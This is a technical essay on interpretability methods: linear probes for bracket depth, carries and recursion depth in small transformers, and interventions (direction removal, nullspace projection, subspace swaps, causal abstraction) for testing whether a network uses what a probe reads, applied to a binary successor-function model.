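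Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, built a two-layer transformer for brackets of limited depth. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes the construction in three steps:

1. The first attention layer computes depth/t.
2. The first feed-forward network turns this value into a vector for the depth, with the vectors for different depths at right angles to each other.
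3. The second attention layer looks for the most recent opening bracket with the same depth as the current position. This is the bracket that must close next.

In ([{}]), the depth after } is 2. The most recent opening bracket at depth 2 is [, so the only closing bracket allowed next is ]. A linear probe would read depth perfectly after the second step, because every depth has its own direction. The network also uses depth here, since its second layer searches by it.

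A transformer can handle limited nesting without counting, however. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes one for a single bracket type and a maximum depth of two. It first marks adjacent matching brackets, then ignores these and marks matching brackets that are now adjacent. It accepts the string if every bracket is marked. In (())(), the first step marks both the inner pair, at depth 2, and the last pair, at depth 1. The step at which a pair is marked depends on how many levels are inside it, whereas depth counts the levels around it. A depth probe could therefore do badly on such a network even though the network handles the nesting correctly.

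### What probes found in bracket models

*Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn, 2025) tested whether trained models contain the count. It used Dyck-1 and three "shuffle" languages, which interleave two, four or six independent Dyck-1 strings, each with its own bracket type. These shuffle languages allow strings such as ([)], and the network needs a separate count for each bracket type.

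Their model had one layer, four attention heads and 64-dimensional states. They call it encoder-only, but it has a causal mask, so tokens cannot attend to later ones. In this respect it is more like a decoder than like the successor encoder. After each token, it predicted every symbol that could legally come next.

The probes predicted the current depth for one bracket type from each token's final state. The dataset contained 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 tokens, with 8,000 for training. Even the linear probes scored well, while probes trained on randomised labels stayed near chance. Tiwari and colleagues also ran their probing code on a Dyck-1 model compiled with Tracr and recovered the depth, which gave them a positive control that the successor papers lacked.

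Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, lists selectivities for these linear probes of 48.8 percentage points for Dyck-1, 68.7 for two bracket types, 83.6 for four and 85.8 for six. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the scores rise because each bracket type's depth changes less often when there are more types. It changes at every token in Dyck-1 but at about every sixth token with six types.

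Having more bracket types also keeps the depth of each type small. With six types and at most 50 tokens, each type has only about four opening brackets, so most depths should lie between 0 and 4, and a constant guess should be right at least a fifth of the time. But a selectivity of 85.8 points means the control probe was right at most 14.2% of the time. The control labels were therefore probably spread more evenly than the real depths, which would make the selectivity larger than the gain over a constant guess. This is a rough estimate that comes from neither paper. The accuracy on real depths must still have been at least 85.8%.

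The score for Dyck-1 may be lower because the task doesn't require the model to track exact depth. An opening bracket is always legal, and a closing bracket is legal whenever the depth is above zero, so the model only has to distinguish zero from positive depths. The ratio depth/t is enough for that.

With many bracket types, the model also has to know which bracket is open. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models with one attention head per layer to predict the next token in bracket strings. The strings had 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. When the opening and closing brackets were at least ten positions apart, the models predicted the closing bracket correctly 98.2% to 100% of the time.

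Their depth probe was a linear regression on the second layer's output, so it predicted depth as a number. They also trained a linear classifier to identify the most recent open bracket. The table shows the results for the model with 64-dimensional states. R² is the share of the variation in depth that the probe explains. It is zero for a probe that always predicts the average depth and negative for one that does worse.

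| Test strings | Depth: correlation | Depth: R² | Open bracket: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the probe's training strings | 0.67 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Longer | 0.18 | −2.20 | 100% |
| Deeper | 0.38 | −1.00 | 100% |

Sharma and colleagues describe depth as strongly decodable, which overstates an R² of 0.44. When they measured the correlation for separate parts of the string, it was only 0.40 to 0.45, which they call weak. Part of the overall correlation probably comes from position, since every string starts and ends near depth zero. In four models trained on more data and harder bracket strings, R² was 0.71 to 0.89.

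The choice of layer may also have lowered the scores. In Yao and colleagues' construction, depth appears in the first layer and is no longer needed once the second attention layer has used it to find the open bracket. A probe on the first layer's output might have scored higher.

Reducing the dimension of the states before probing can also hide depth. *H-Probes* (2026) looks for tree structure in Qwen language models. It fits its probe for tree distances to ten principal components of the states, the directions in which they vary most. Sharma and colleagues' depth probe had an R² of 0.44 on the full states of their bracket model, but 0.08 on ten principal components. The depth that the probe could read from the full states therefore lay mostly along directions in which they varied little.

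For the successor function, depth alone describes the whole stack. A bracket model has to track more than depth, because the prefixes ([ and [( have the same depth but need different closing brackets. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) therefore probes for the open brackets themselves, with one linear probe for the most recent, another for the one before it, and so on. Its main model, which is recurrent, was trained with a maximum depth of 5. It tracked the open brackets at depths of up to 10 better than the other sequence models did, although the probes had to be retrained to cover the extra levels.

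### Trees in sentences, grammars and code

Depth also exists in sentences, as the number of steps from the root of the parse tree to a word. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix B such that

‖Bh‖² ≈ depth of the word

where h is the word's hidden state and ‖Bh‖ is the length of the vector after the linear map. A second version uses ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² to predict the number of steps between two words in the tree. They found suitable maps for ELMo and for BERT, which is an encoder, but not for their baselines.

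Squared length suits a tree because it can count the steps from the root. Suppose each step down adds a unit vector at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of their sum is the number of steps. In this ideal case, an ordinary linear probe would also work, since it could add up the components along all the step directions. But if each step could point either way along its direction, the components could cancel out in a weighted sum, and only the squared length would still give the depth.

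The distance version adds little for the successor function because the function's calls form a chain. The distance between two calls is just the distance between their tokens, which the positional encodings already contain. The distance version can also do poorly on trees that branch. Sharma and colleagues fitted a similar probe, without the squaring, to their bracket model and got a correlation of 0.35 and an R² of −0.17.

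In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied artificial languages generated by context-free grammars, which are sets of rules that replace a symbol with a sequence of other symbols. They found that the hidden states of GPT-style decoder-only models captured the grammatical structure of long, ambiguous strings. Encoder-only models such as BERT learned very deeply nested grammars less well, possibly because they are trained to fill in missing tokens, and nearby tokens are often enough for that. The successor encoder has a different training task, so we can't use this comparison to predict what it will learn. But the comparison shows that access to the whole input does not guarantee that an encoder will represent depth well.

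For code, *Refit the Probe* labels each token in Python functions with the number of brackets open at that point. It calls this "bracket counting" because the count includes brackets inside comments and text strings, which do not nest. The labels were also very uneven. Only 7 of the 16 possible values occurred in 2,000 pieces of code, and overall accuracy differed from balanced accuracy by up to 0.55.

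The probed models were Pythia, a decoder-only transformer, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. Both had been fine-tuned to output the count, so a successful probe shows little about what a code model learns without being taught to count. The count also does not measure call depth. In f([x]), two brackets are open at x but there is only one function call, and a recursive function can call itself many times while its text contains a single call.

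### Carries in addition

In the successor function, the recursive segment is the run of bits that pass on a carry, so a probe for carries is close to a probe for recursion depth. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) trained such probes on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer decoder-only language model that solved 97.29% of additions with up to six digits. For additions of three-digit numbers, the probes used the state of the last token before the answer to predict whether there was a carry at the units, tens or hundreds. Half the examples in each dataset had a carry, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy began to rise steadily at about layer 14 and was close to 100% for all three places by layer 19.

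A baseline of 50% is too low, because the carry can be partly predicted from the sum, and Yan's probes could also read the sum almost perfectly by layer 19. If the last digit of the sum is 0, for example, nine pairs of final digits produce a carry and only one pair, 0 and 0, does not. A count over all pairs of final digits shows that guessing the carry from the sum's last digit alone would be right about 75% of the time on balanced data, and Yan's probes did much better.

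But the probes may have calculated the carries themselves. The units produce a carry when their digits add up to more than 9, which a probe can test with a weighted sum. To test for a carry from the tens, it can give the tens digits ten times the weight of the units digits and check whether the total is above 99. A linear probe can therefore read every carry from a state that contains the digits of both numbers in linear form, even if the model has computed no carries. The rise between layers 14 and 19 could mean that the carries appear in those layers, or that the digits reach the last token there. A probe for the individual digits would help distinguish these explanations.

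*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) probed Qwen3-4B, another decoder-only model, while it added three ten-digit numbers. Small probes could read the carry, the correct digit and the model's own predicted digit from a single final-layer state, including when the model was about to make a mistake. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model estimates a continuous "carry potential".

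Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next lower column, r₂ the sum in the column below that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. If the two lower columns add up to 14 and 11, for example, Φ is 1.51 and the carry is 1. In their account, errors occur when noise pushes the estimate across a whole number.

This method would be fragile in a successor model, which adds one to a binary number. By the same formula, the potential at a bit with k lower bits is the value of those bits plus one, divided by 2^k. It is 16/16 at the top bit of 31, which receives a carry, and 15/16 at the top bit of 30, which does not. Each additional one in a run below a bit halves this gap. Long numbers often contain such runs above the boundary, so a noisy estimate of the potential would cause many errors on ordinary numbers. Zhang and colleagues' natural-order models were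 nearly perfect on these numbers, which suggests that they do not compute carries this way.

In the five- to eight-digit models in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, linear probes detected the final carry, which takes the lower digits into account, at the positions where the model produces the answer. In an encoder-decoder model, those positions would be in the decoder, so a probe on the encoder would miss the carry. But an encoder can also compute the carry, as Kruthoff's encoder-only addition models show.

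### Nested logic read through the output layer

*Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He) follows nested expressions through a GPT-2 model (a decoder-only transformer) trained to decide whether they are true or false. Instead of a trained probe, the study uses the model's own output layer, applied to the last token's state after each of six layers. The readings show how strongly a state favours an answer, not whether it contains the depth. The table gives the readings for the correct answer, which is "true" in every example.

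| Depth of the example | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

He concludes that the model evaluates deeper operators in later layers. The readings do settle later for the deeper examples, and adding an operator without increasing the depth barely changed them. But if each layer resolved one level, the depth-3 example should settle after layer 3, and its reading is still only 0.52 after layer 4. All four examples reach a high value at layer 5.

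The examples are also a poor test of recursion. The depth-3 example is 1 OR ((1 AND 0) AND 1), and all the others likewise join something true to a nested part with OR. The answer is "true" whatever the nested part evaluates to, so the model could get it right without evaluating the deep operators.

Models with four and eight layers differed by at most one percentage point at every depth up to 10. If the number of layers set the limit, the eight-layer models should have handled deeper expressions than the four-layer models. The paper presents this result as evidence of a general limit of transformers, but it is at least as consistent with the models having learned shortcuts for the depths in their training data.

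### A rule that probes could find in only some models

Chen and colleagues probed for a rule rather than a depth, but their results are relevant because some of their models solved the task even though the probes failed. Their decoder-only models continued number sequences that followed one of two rules, both modulo 127. Under the first, each new number was the sum of the previous two. Under the second, it was twice the previous number plus three times the one before that.

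The probes easily recovered the rule from the second layer's feed-forward units in the two-layer models, but they performed at chance in the one-layer models. In one of the one-layer models, they scored 49.0% on the attention output and 49.3% on the feed-forward units. Yet when Chen and colleagues gave that model six random numbers followed by two that obeyed one of the rules, it predicted the next number correctly in 99.5% of cases for one rule and 100% for the other.

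The model could have done this without identifying the rule. By a calculation based on the paper's algebra, every sequence of either kind satisfies

qₜ = 3qₜ₋₁ + 2qₜ₋₂ − 5qₜ₋₃ − 3qₜ₋₄

again up to remainders after division by 127. A model using this formula would need the last four numbers but never the rule. Another of Chen and colleagues' tests excludes this. They replaced the fourth-last number with every possible value and kept the last three, and the one-layer model was still right more than 95% of the time. The formula would almost always have given the wrong answer.

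The one-layer model's prediction therefore depends on which rule the last three numbers follow, but linear probes could not recover the rule at either place they were applied. Location also mattered in the two-layer models. In one of them, a probe on the second layer's attention output scored 50.2%, while a probe on the same layer's feed-forward units scored 98.4%. A successor encoder might similarly encode which numbers need recursion in a form that a linear probe misses.

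### Why a successor model has less need for depth

Bracket models have to make a prediction that depends on depth after every token. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses brackets with a depth limit, where an opening bracket is legal if the depth is below the limit, a matching closing bracket is legal if the depth is above zero, and the string may end only at depth zero. A string of n bracket pairs has 2n + 1 positions at which losing track of depth can reduce the model's accuracy. The model only needs to detect when the depth is zero or at the limit, but each bracket changes the depth by one, so counting is a natural way to do this.

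The successor encoder makes no predictions itself, so training affects it only through the decoder's output. Once the decoder has the boundary's location, it can produce a correct output without information about how many calls the function made.

Uniform attention is also enough for a bracket model to compute depth, but it helps a successor model very little. Bracket depth depends only on how many tokens of each kind have occurred, while recursion depth also depends on their order, so 11 and 13 have different depths even though they contain the same bits. A causal mask would help if the number were in reverse order, because each token could then attend only to itself and the lower bits, and the share of ones among the lower bits would indicate whether a carry arrives. The successor encoder has no mask, so its attention heads must use the positional encodings to exclude the higher bits.

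An experiment could narrow this difference by training a model with a causal mask to read a number in reverse order and predict the successor's bit at each input token. Every prediction would then depend on whether a carry arrives at that position, much as every prediction in a bracket model depends on the open brackets. If a carry probe succeeded on this model and failed on the original encoder, with the same code and the same amount of data, the difference in results would most likely come from what the two models have to compute.

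## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe that reads recursion depth from an encoder state shows that the state varies with depth along some direction. The decoder multiplies the same state by its own matrices, which may discard that direction completely. This could easily happen in a successor model that searches for the boundary, because a probe can read depth as the difference between two positions even if the decoder uses only the positions themselves.

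To test whether a network uses a variable, researchers change the network's hidden states during a run and check whether the output changes as expected. The weakest test removes only the direction the probe found. A stronger test removes every direction from which a linear probe can read the variable. The strongest test replaces the variable's value with its value from another input, which lets researchers predict a specific new output rather than just a loss of accuracy.

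### Removing one direction

If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the state h becomes

h′ = h − (h · w)w

The subtraction removes the component of h along w, and the rest of the network then runs as usual. Researchers commonly take a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the network depends on the variable, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

Both conclusions depend on the variable being gone. In *Refit the Probe*, Yuhang Jiang checked this by training a new probe on the changed states. The networks had four layers and 128-dimensional states, and included transformers, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state instead of using attention) and two kinds of recurrent network. They learned three tasks on sequences of 40 symbols: computing parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd or even), tracking the arrangement of three objects through a series of reshufflings,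 and giving the current depth of nested brackets, up to 10.

The new probes did as well as the old ones. For bracket depth in the transformer's first layer, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the removal. For parity in Mamba's last layer, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. The new probe still recovered its accuracy when Jiang removed all the directions that the original probe used (ten for the eleven depth classes).

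A two-coordinate example from the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose a state contains a yes-or-no variable y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. The network's accuracy collapses if the rest of the network uses the first coordinate, but doesn't change if it uses the second. The state still contains y in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network could work without it.

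Jiang's networks followed both patterns. Removing one direction cost the transformer close to a third of its accuracy on brackets, but cost the networks at most 4.9% on parity and the reshuffling task. (An appendix gives drops of 19% and 32% for two of the parity networks, which seems to contradict this, so the sizes are uncertain. The argument depends on the new probes, not on these figures.)

Two further checks from the paper are easy to apply to a successor model. The first is to confirm that the probe and the removal act on the same vector, since software may return a layer's state before or after normalisation. The second, for probes trained on rescaled coordinates, is to convert the probe's weights back and confirm that the original states vary along the resulting direction. If they hardly vary, removing that direction does nothing, regardless of what the network uses.

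### Removing every linear trace

In iterative nullspace projection, researchers train a probe, remove its direction, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. They then delete all the collected directions together while the network runs. Amnesic probing, which *Refit the Probe* credits to Elazar and colleagues (2021), measures how this deletion affects the network's behaviour.

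Deleting many directions can damage a network even if they are unrelated to the variable, so Jiang also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that each network lost, with the loss from random directions after the slash. For brackets, it shows the loss after deleting 32 directions, because the full procedure removed 100 of the 128, and deleting that many random directions also did a lot of damage.

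| Network | Parity, full removal | Reshuffling, full removal | Bracket depth, 32 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 94.5% / 0.1% | 96.8% / 3.9% | 82.9% / 3.8% |
| Mamba | 46.4% / 0.0% | 97.4% / 1.0% | 56.4% / 3.2% |
| Mamba-2 | 97.2% / 0.0% | 98.1% / 2.1% | 67.2% / 1.0% |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 96.5% / 0.0% | 92.5% / 0.0% | 57.1% / 28.1% |
| GRU (recurrent) | 77.9% / 2.4% | 85.3% / 2.8% | 72.6% / 14.0% |

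Jiang concludes that the networks depend on the readable representations for most of the task, although removing a single direction had made some of these representations look unused. The contrast with removing random directions is striking, but the parity and reshuffling results are weak evidence for this conclusion. In those tasks the variable is the answer itself, and in nearly all the networks Jiang removed it at the last layer. Presumably only a normalisation step and the output layer follow. An output layer is much like a linear probe, so removing all linearly readable information about the answer just before it should destroy the output almost by definition. The bracket results come from earlier layers, so they are better evidence that later computation depends on what the probe reads.

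The removal was also often incomplete. After 100 directions were deleted, a new probe could still read parity from the LSTM with 85.9% accuracy, even though the network had lost nearly all of its own accuracy. By the paper's standard, that loss can't show that the network needs the information, because the information was still there. Larger models had the same problem. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia and Mamba models with 160 and 130 million parameters, and deleting up to 256 of their 768 directions lowered their performance on parity by 71% and 89%, compared with about 2% for random directions. But across both models and two tasks, the probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs.

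In one run of the small Mamba network, by contrast, deleting 23 directions reduced a new parity probe's accuracy to 51.4%, essentially chance, without hurting the network's performance. Parity may have survived in a nonlinear form that the final normalisation could still use. Removing linear traces cannot rule this out, so a network that keeps working may still be using the variable.

Removal has another weakness as a test for recursion depth. Apart from the number one, a number has depth 0 exactly when its lowest bit is zero, so erasing all linear information about depth also erases much of the information about the lowest bit. A successor model needs that bit whatever its algorithm, so it would probably fail without it even if it didn't use depth. If the model kept working, that would not show that it ignores depth, since the decoder could still work out the depth by comparing the symbols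 at different tokens.

### Readability at different layers

Jiang's results suggest that the layer where the probe does best, which most researchers would choose, is often the wrong place to remove or swap a variable. The table shows probe accuracy after each layer of the small networks, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task and network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
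| Parity, transformer | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Parity, Mamba | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Parity, LSTM | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Reshuffling, transformer | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Reshuffling, Mamba | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Reshuffling, LSTM | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bracket depth, Mamba | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
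| Bracket depth, LSTM | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A probe can read bracket depth from the transformer's first layer, where all four attention heads spread their weight almost evenly over the preceding tokens. In theory, uniform attention is enough to compute depth. But on strings three times as long as those in training, the transformer was right only 37.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the LSTM. Being able to read depth early and almost perfectly at the training length therefore doesn't show that the network learned a general way to count.

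In the fine-tuned models, removing the probe's direction did the most damage at a different layer from the one where the probe was best. In the 12-layer Pythia model, the bracket-depth probe was best at the last layer, with 98.8%, but removing its direction reduced above-chance accuracy most at the eighth, by about 30%. In the 24-layer Mamba model, the probe was also best at the last layer, where removal reduced above-chance accuracy by 0.7%, compared with 46% at the twentieth. These drops varied widely between runs, and removing one direction doesn't test whether a model needs the variable. They still show that intervening only at the layer with the best probe could miss a large effect.

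In Mamba's second-to-last layer, Jiang replaced the whole state at one position with the state from another input. This moved the output scores 97.5% of the way to the other input's scores on parity and 98.4% on brackets. Removing only the probe's direction there had done little. The whole state was nearly enough to determine the answer at that position, even though no single direction was essential.

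The output a network is trained to produce also affects what a probe can read. Jiang trained transformers on the same strings, some to name the most recent open bracket and others to give only the depth. After the third layer, probes identified the open bracket with 96.1% accuracy in the first group and 54.3% in the second, where chance is 50%. This supports the suspicion that successor models lack a readable depth because their task doesn't require one. Jiang did not find the difference in models with 1.4 billion parameters when comparing them at equal task accuracy, but the successor models are much closer in size to Jiang's small models.

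Jiang also predicted in advance how early the relevant variable would become readable in three new tasks, and none of the predictions held for both transformers and Mamba. In a task involving carries in base 4, the carries were readable much earlier than predicted, and a probe given only the current column scored 87.6%.

### Swapping the depth between two runs

In an interchange intervention, the network runs on one input, the base, while part of its internal state takes the value it would have for another input, the source. Replacing a whole state moves everything in it. To move a single variable, researchers swap a subspace. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the procedure as rotating both states, copying the variable's subspace from source to base, and rotating back before the run continues. If P projects a state onto the directions that a depth probe uses, the changed state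 is

h′ = h_base − P h_base + P h_source

The directions can also be found without a probe. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) describes distributed alignment search, which looks for a rotation that gives each variable of a proposed algorithm its own subspace. Training adjusts the rotation so that swapping a subspace's values between inputs produces the output that the algorithm predicts. The usual score is the share of new swaps that produce the predicted output.

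Zhang and colleagues report no swap of this kind, but the prediction for a successor model is easy to work out. Take 11101 (29) as the base and 10011 (19) as the source, written in ordinary binary. The base has depth 1 and output 11110. The source has depth 2 and output 10100. Now suppose that the model stores the depth, and that we move only the source's depth into the run on the base:

1. The model receives depth 2, so it writes two zeros at the low end.
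2. It writes a one in the next place.
3. It copies the two remaining bits, which are still those of the base, 11.

The result is 11100, or 28, which matches neither of the original outputs. General damage to the state is unlikely to produce exactly this number, so the swap is a much more specific test than removal.

| Output after the swap | Number | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11100 | 28 | The model took the depth or boundary from the source and the other bits from the base |
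| 11110 | 30 | The swapped part had no effect |
| 10100 | 20 | The swapped part contained the rest of the source number too |
| 11010 | 26 | The model flipped the three lowest bits, as it would if the swap had moved carry flags |
| Anything else | – | The swap probably made a state that the decoder cannot process normally |

An unchanged output is the hardest result to interpret. The decoder may not use depth, or it may use a second copy of it that the swap left in place, as in the (y, y) example. It may also compute depth from the symbols, which still come from the base input.

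The output 11100 also needs a second test, because a model that stores the boundary's position would produce it too. Padding can distinguish the two explanations. In reverse order, if the base has five padding tokens and the source has four, the boundary is at position 7 in both inputs. Swapping the absolute position would then leave the output at 11110, while swapping the depth would still give 11100.

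The swap could also produce 11100 in a simpler way, without any depth variable. The third and fourth bits from the left are 10 in the base and 01 in the source. If the swapped directions also carry symbols, the swap could turn the base into 11011 (27), whose correct successor is 11100. Swapping only at the first and last bits is safer because they are the same in both numbers, so their own symbols cannot explain a changed output. However, this test would miss a depth that the encoder stores elsewhere.

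The swap can show that the depth alone was moved only if moving the whole number would give a different output. With 10001 as the base and 10011 as the source, both give 10100. A useful control is to swap between two numbers of the same depth. For example, 11101 as the base and 10001 as the source both have depth 1, so the output should stay at 11110. As with removal, swapping random directions measures how much damage the operation does by itself.

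### What single components miss

Swaps at one attention head or one layer can miss a computation spread over several parts of the network. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, by Kaiyue Wen and colleagues, studies the limits of examining parts separately, using two-layer transformers that complete nested brackets. In the textbook solution, an attention head attends to the most recent open bracket, so someone who finds such a head might reasonably think they had found the algorithm.

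The paper proves that many other attention patterns work equally well. For a simplified first layer that passes on only each bracket's type and depth, it derives a condition on the second. A matching pair such as ( and ) should not affect any later prediction, so what the attention layer adds for the two brackets has to cancel:

u(open) + u(close) = 0

This condition barely constrains where attention goes. Even uniform attention can satisfy it, and transformers with fixed uniform attention reached more than 99% accuracy in the experiments.

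Ordinary training did not tend to produce the textbook pattern either. All the standard models were right at least 97% of the time on strings like those in training, but models trained from different random starting points had attention patterns that differed almost as much as random patterns would. The average distance between two patterns was 2.20 with positional encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random ones. Another theorem shows that two transformers that compute different functions can have the same values in any one weight matrix, so inspecting a single matrix can't identify the function.

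This makes the recursion heads in the successor models weaker evidence than they look. An attention map that fits one algorithm also fits others, and the lack of a clear map doesn't rule any out. However, Wen and colleagues say their results don't contradict work that reconstructs complete circuits. Swapping the encoder's final output at every token avoids much of the problem because it covers every route into the decoder.

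### Swaps that succeed for the wrong reason

According to *Refit the Probe*, Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed that a subspace swap can change the output through a path that the network doesn't normally use. Here is a small example, which comes from neither paper. Suppose the first coordinate of a state is the depth, and the decoder reads only the second, which is 0 for every ordinary input. Depth 1 gives the state (1, 0) and depth 2 gives (2, 0). If we use the depth-2 state as the source and swap its component along the diagonal between the two coordinates into the depth-1 state, (1, 0) becomes (1.5, 0.5). The second coordinate is no longer 0, so the output may change by an amount that depends on the source's depth, even though the decoder never receives the depth on ordinary inputs.

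*Parasite Features* (2026) finds a similar problem in learned alignments. Linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper argues that the risk grows as the maps become more flexible.

The extreme case is a map with no restrictions. An algorithm counts as an abstraction of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

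τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The map τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's variables. In the worked example, i swaps the subspace, ω(i) sets the depth to 2, and both sides should end in 11100.

Nothing in this condition requires the translation to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed any reversible translation of the hidden states and proved that almost any algorithm for a task then fits almost any network that solves it. The proof has five assumptions:

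- The possible inputs can be listed, as text strings can.
- Different inputs always lead to different states at every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network's layers can accommodate the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The successor task shows why such a translation exists. A correct model's encoder states identify the input number, so a sufficiently flexible map can compute the depth from them and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map can calculate that the output should be 11100 and translate back to a state from which the decoder produces it. The swap succeeds even if the model has never computed a depth, because the map computes it instead, as an overly powerful probe would.

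Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. In one task, a small network was given four vectors and had to decide whether the first two matched if and only if the last two did. With linear maps, an algorithm that compares each pair separately fitted the early layers much better than the third layer. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, and the fit reached more than 80% even in an untrained network. In the second task, a sentence introduces two people and the model has to name the one who receives something. The proposed algorithm had a single variable, the order of the names. Nonlinear maps fitted it perfectly to untrained Pythia language models, which cannot do the task.

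There are good replies to this, some from Sutter and colleagues. Their theorem proves that a perfect map exists but doesn't show that anyone could learn it from limited data, and they compare such a map to extreme overfitting. The learned map failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the training sentences. One algorithm, which copies the first vector to an intermediate variable, also fit poorly in practice, staying near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map.

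As one Pythia model learned the task, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly with the model's, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues take this as intuitive support for linear maps but say they cannot justify the preference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

Geiger and colleagues discuss an older version of the problem from philosophy. If a physical system implements a computation whenever some mapping connects their states, then systems implement far too many computations, so many philosophers concluded that only some mappings should count. Geiger and colleagues argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach the question. In practice, if an alignment supports a claim about the model, it should predict the results of swaps on inputs that weren't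 used to find it.

For a successor model, one could fit the alignment on short numbers, test it on longer ones, and repeat the search on an untrained model. Using the depth probe's own directions is more cautious. The probe is trained on depth labels, without information about how the decoder uses the states, so its directions have not been tuned to produce 11100. A successful swap along them is therefore better evidence than the same success after an alignment search. If the swap fails, a search may still find directions that the probe missed.

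### Interventions after a failed probe

A failed probe gives researchers no direction to remove or swap, but they can still change things they know how to control. For example, Zhang and colleagues moved positional encodings in the natural-order decoder. The start of the recursive segment moved with the encoding, which showed that the decoder uses that position. This result would hold even if no linear probe could find the position in the hidden states, because it doesn't depend on how they represent it.

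This supports probing for the boundary's position instead of the depth, but it leaves open whether the encoder or the decoder finds the boundary.

Swapping whole encoder states could test this without a probe. If the encoder passes on only each token's symbol and position, and the decoder does the rest, then replacing some of the base's token states with the source's should have the same effect as replacing the bits. For example, let the base be 11101 and the source 10011. Replacing the second state should act like changing the input to 10101, so the output should be 10110. Replacing the third and fourth states should act like changing the input to 11011, so the output should be 11100. Replacing the first and last states changes no bits, so the output should stay at 11110.

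An encoder that shares the depth among its tokens should break this pattern. If the first and last states carry the depth and the decoder uses it, swapping only those two should change the output even though their symbols are the same. If every token carries the depth, swapping the third and fourth states leaves three tokens with depth 1 and two with depth 2, and I would not expect the decoder to produce 11100 reliably. If many such swaps always gave the successor of the recombined number, that would be good evidence that the encoder does not compute the depth for the decoder, in linear or nonlinear form.
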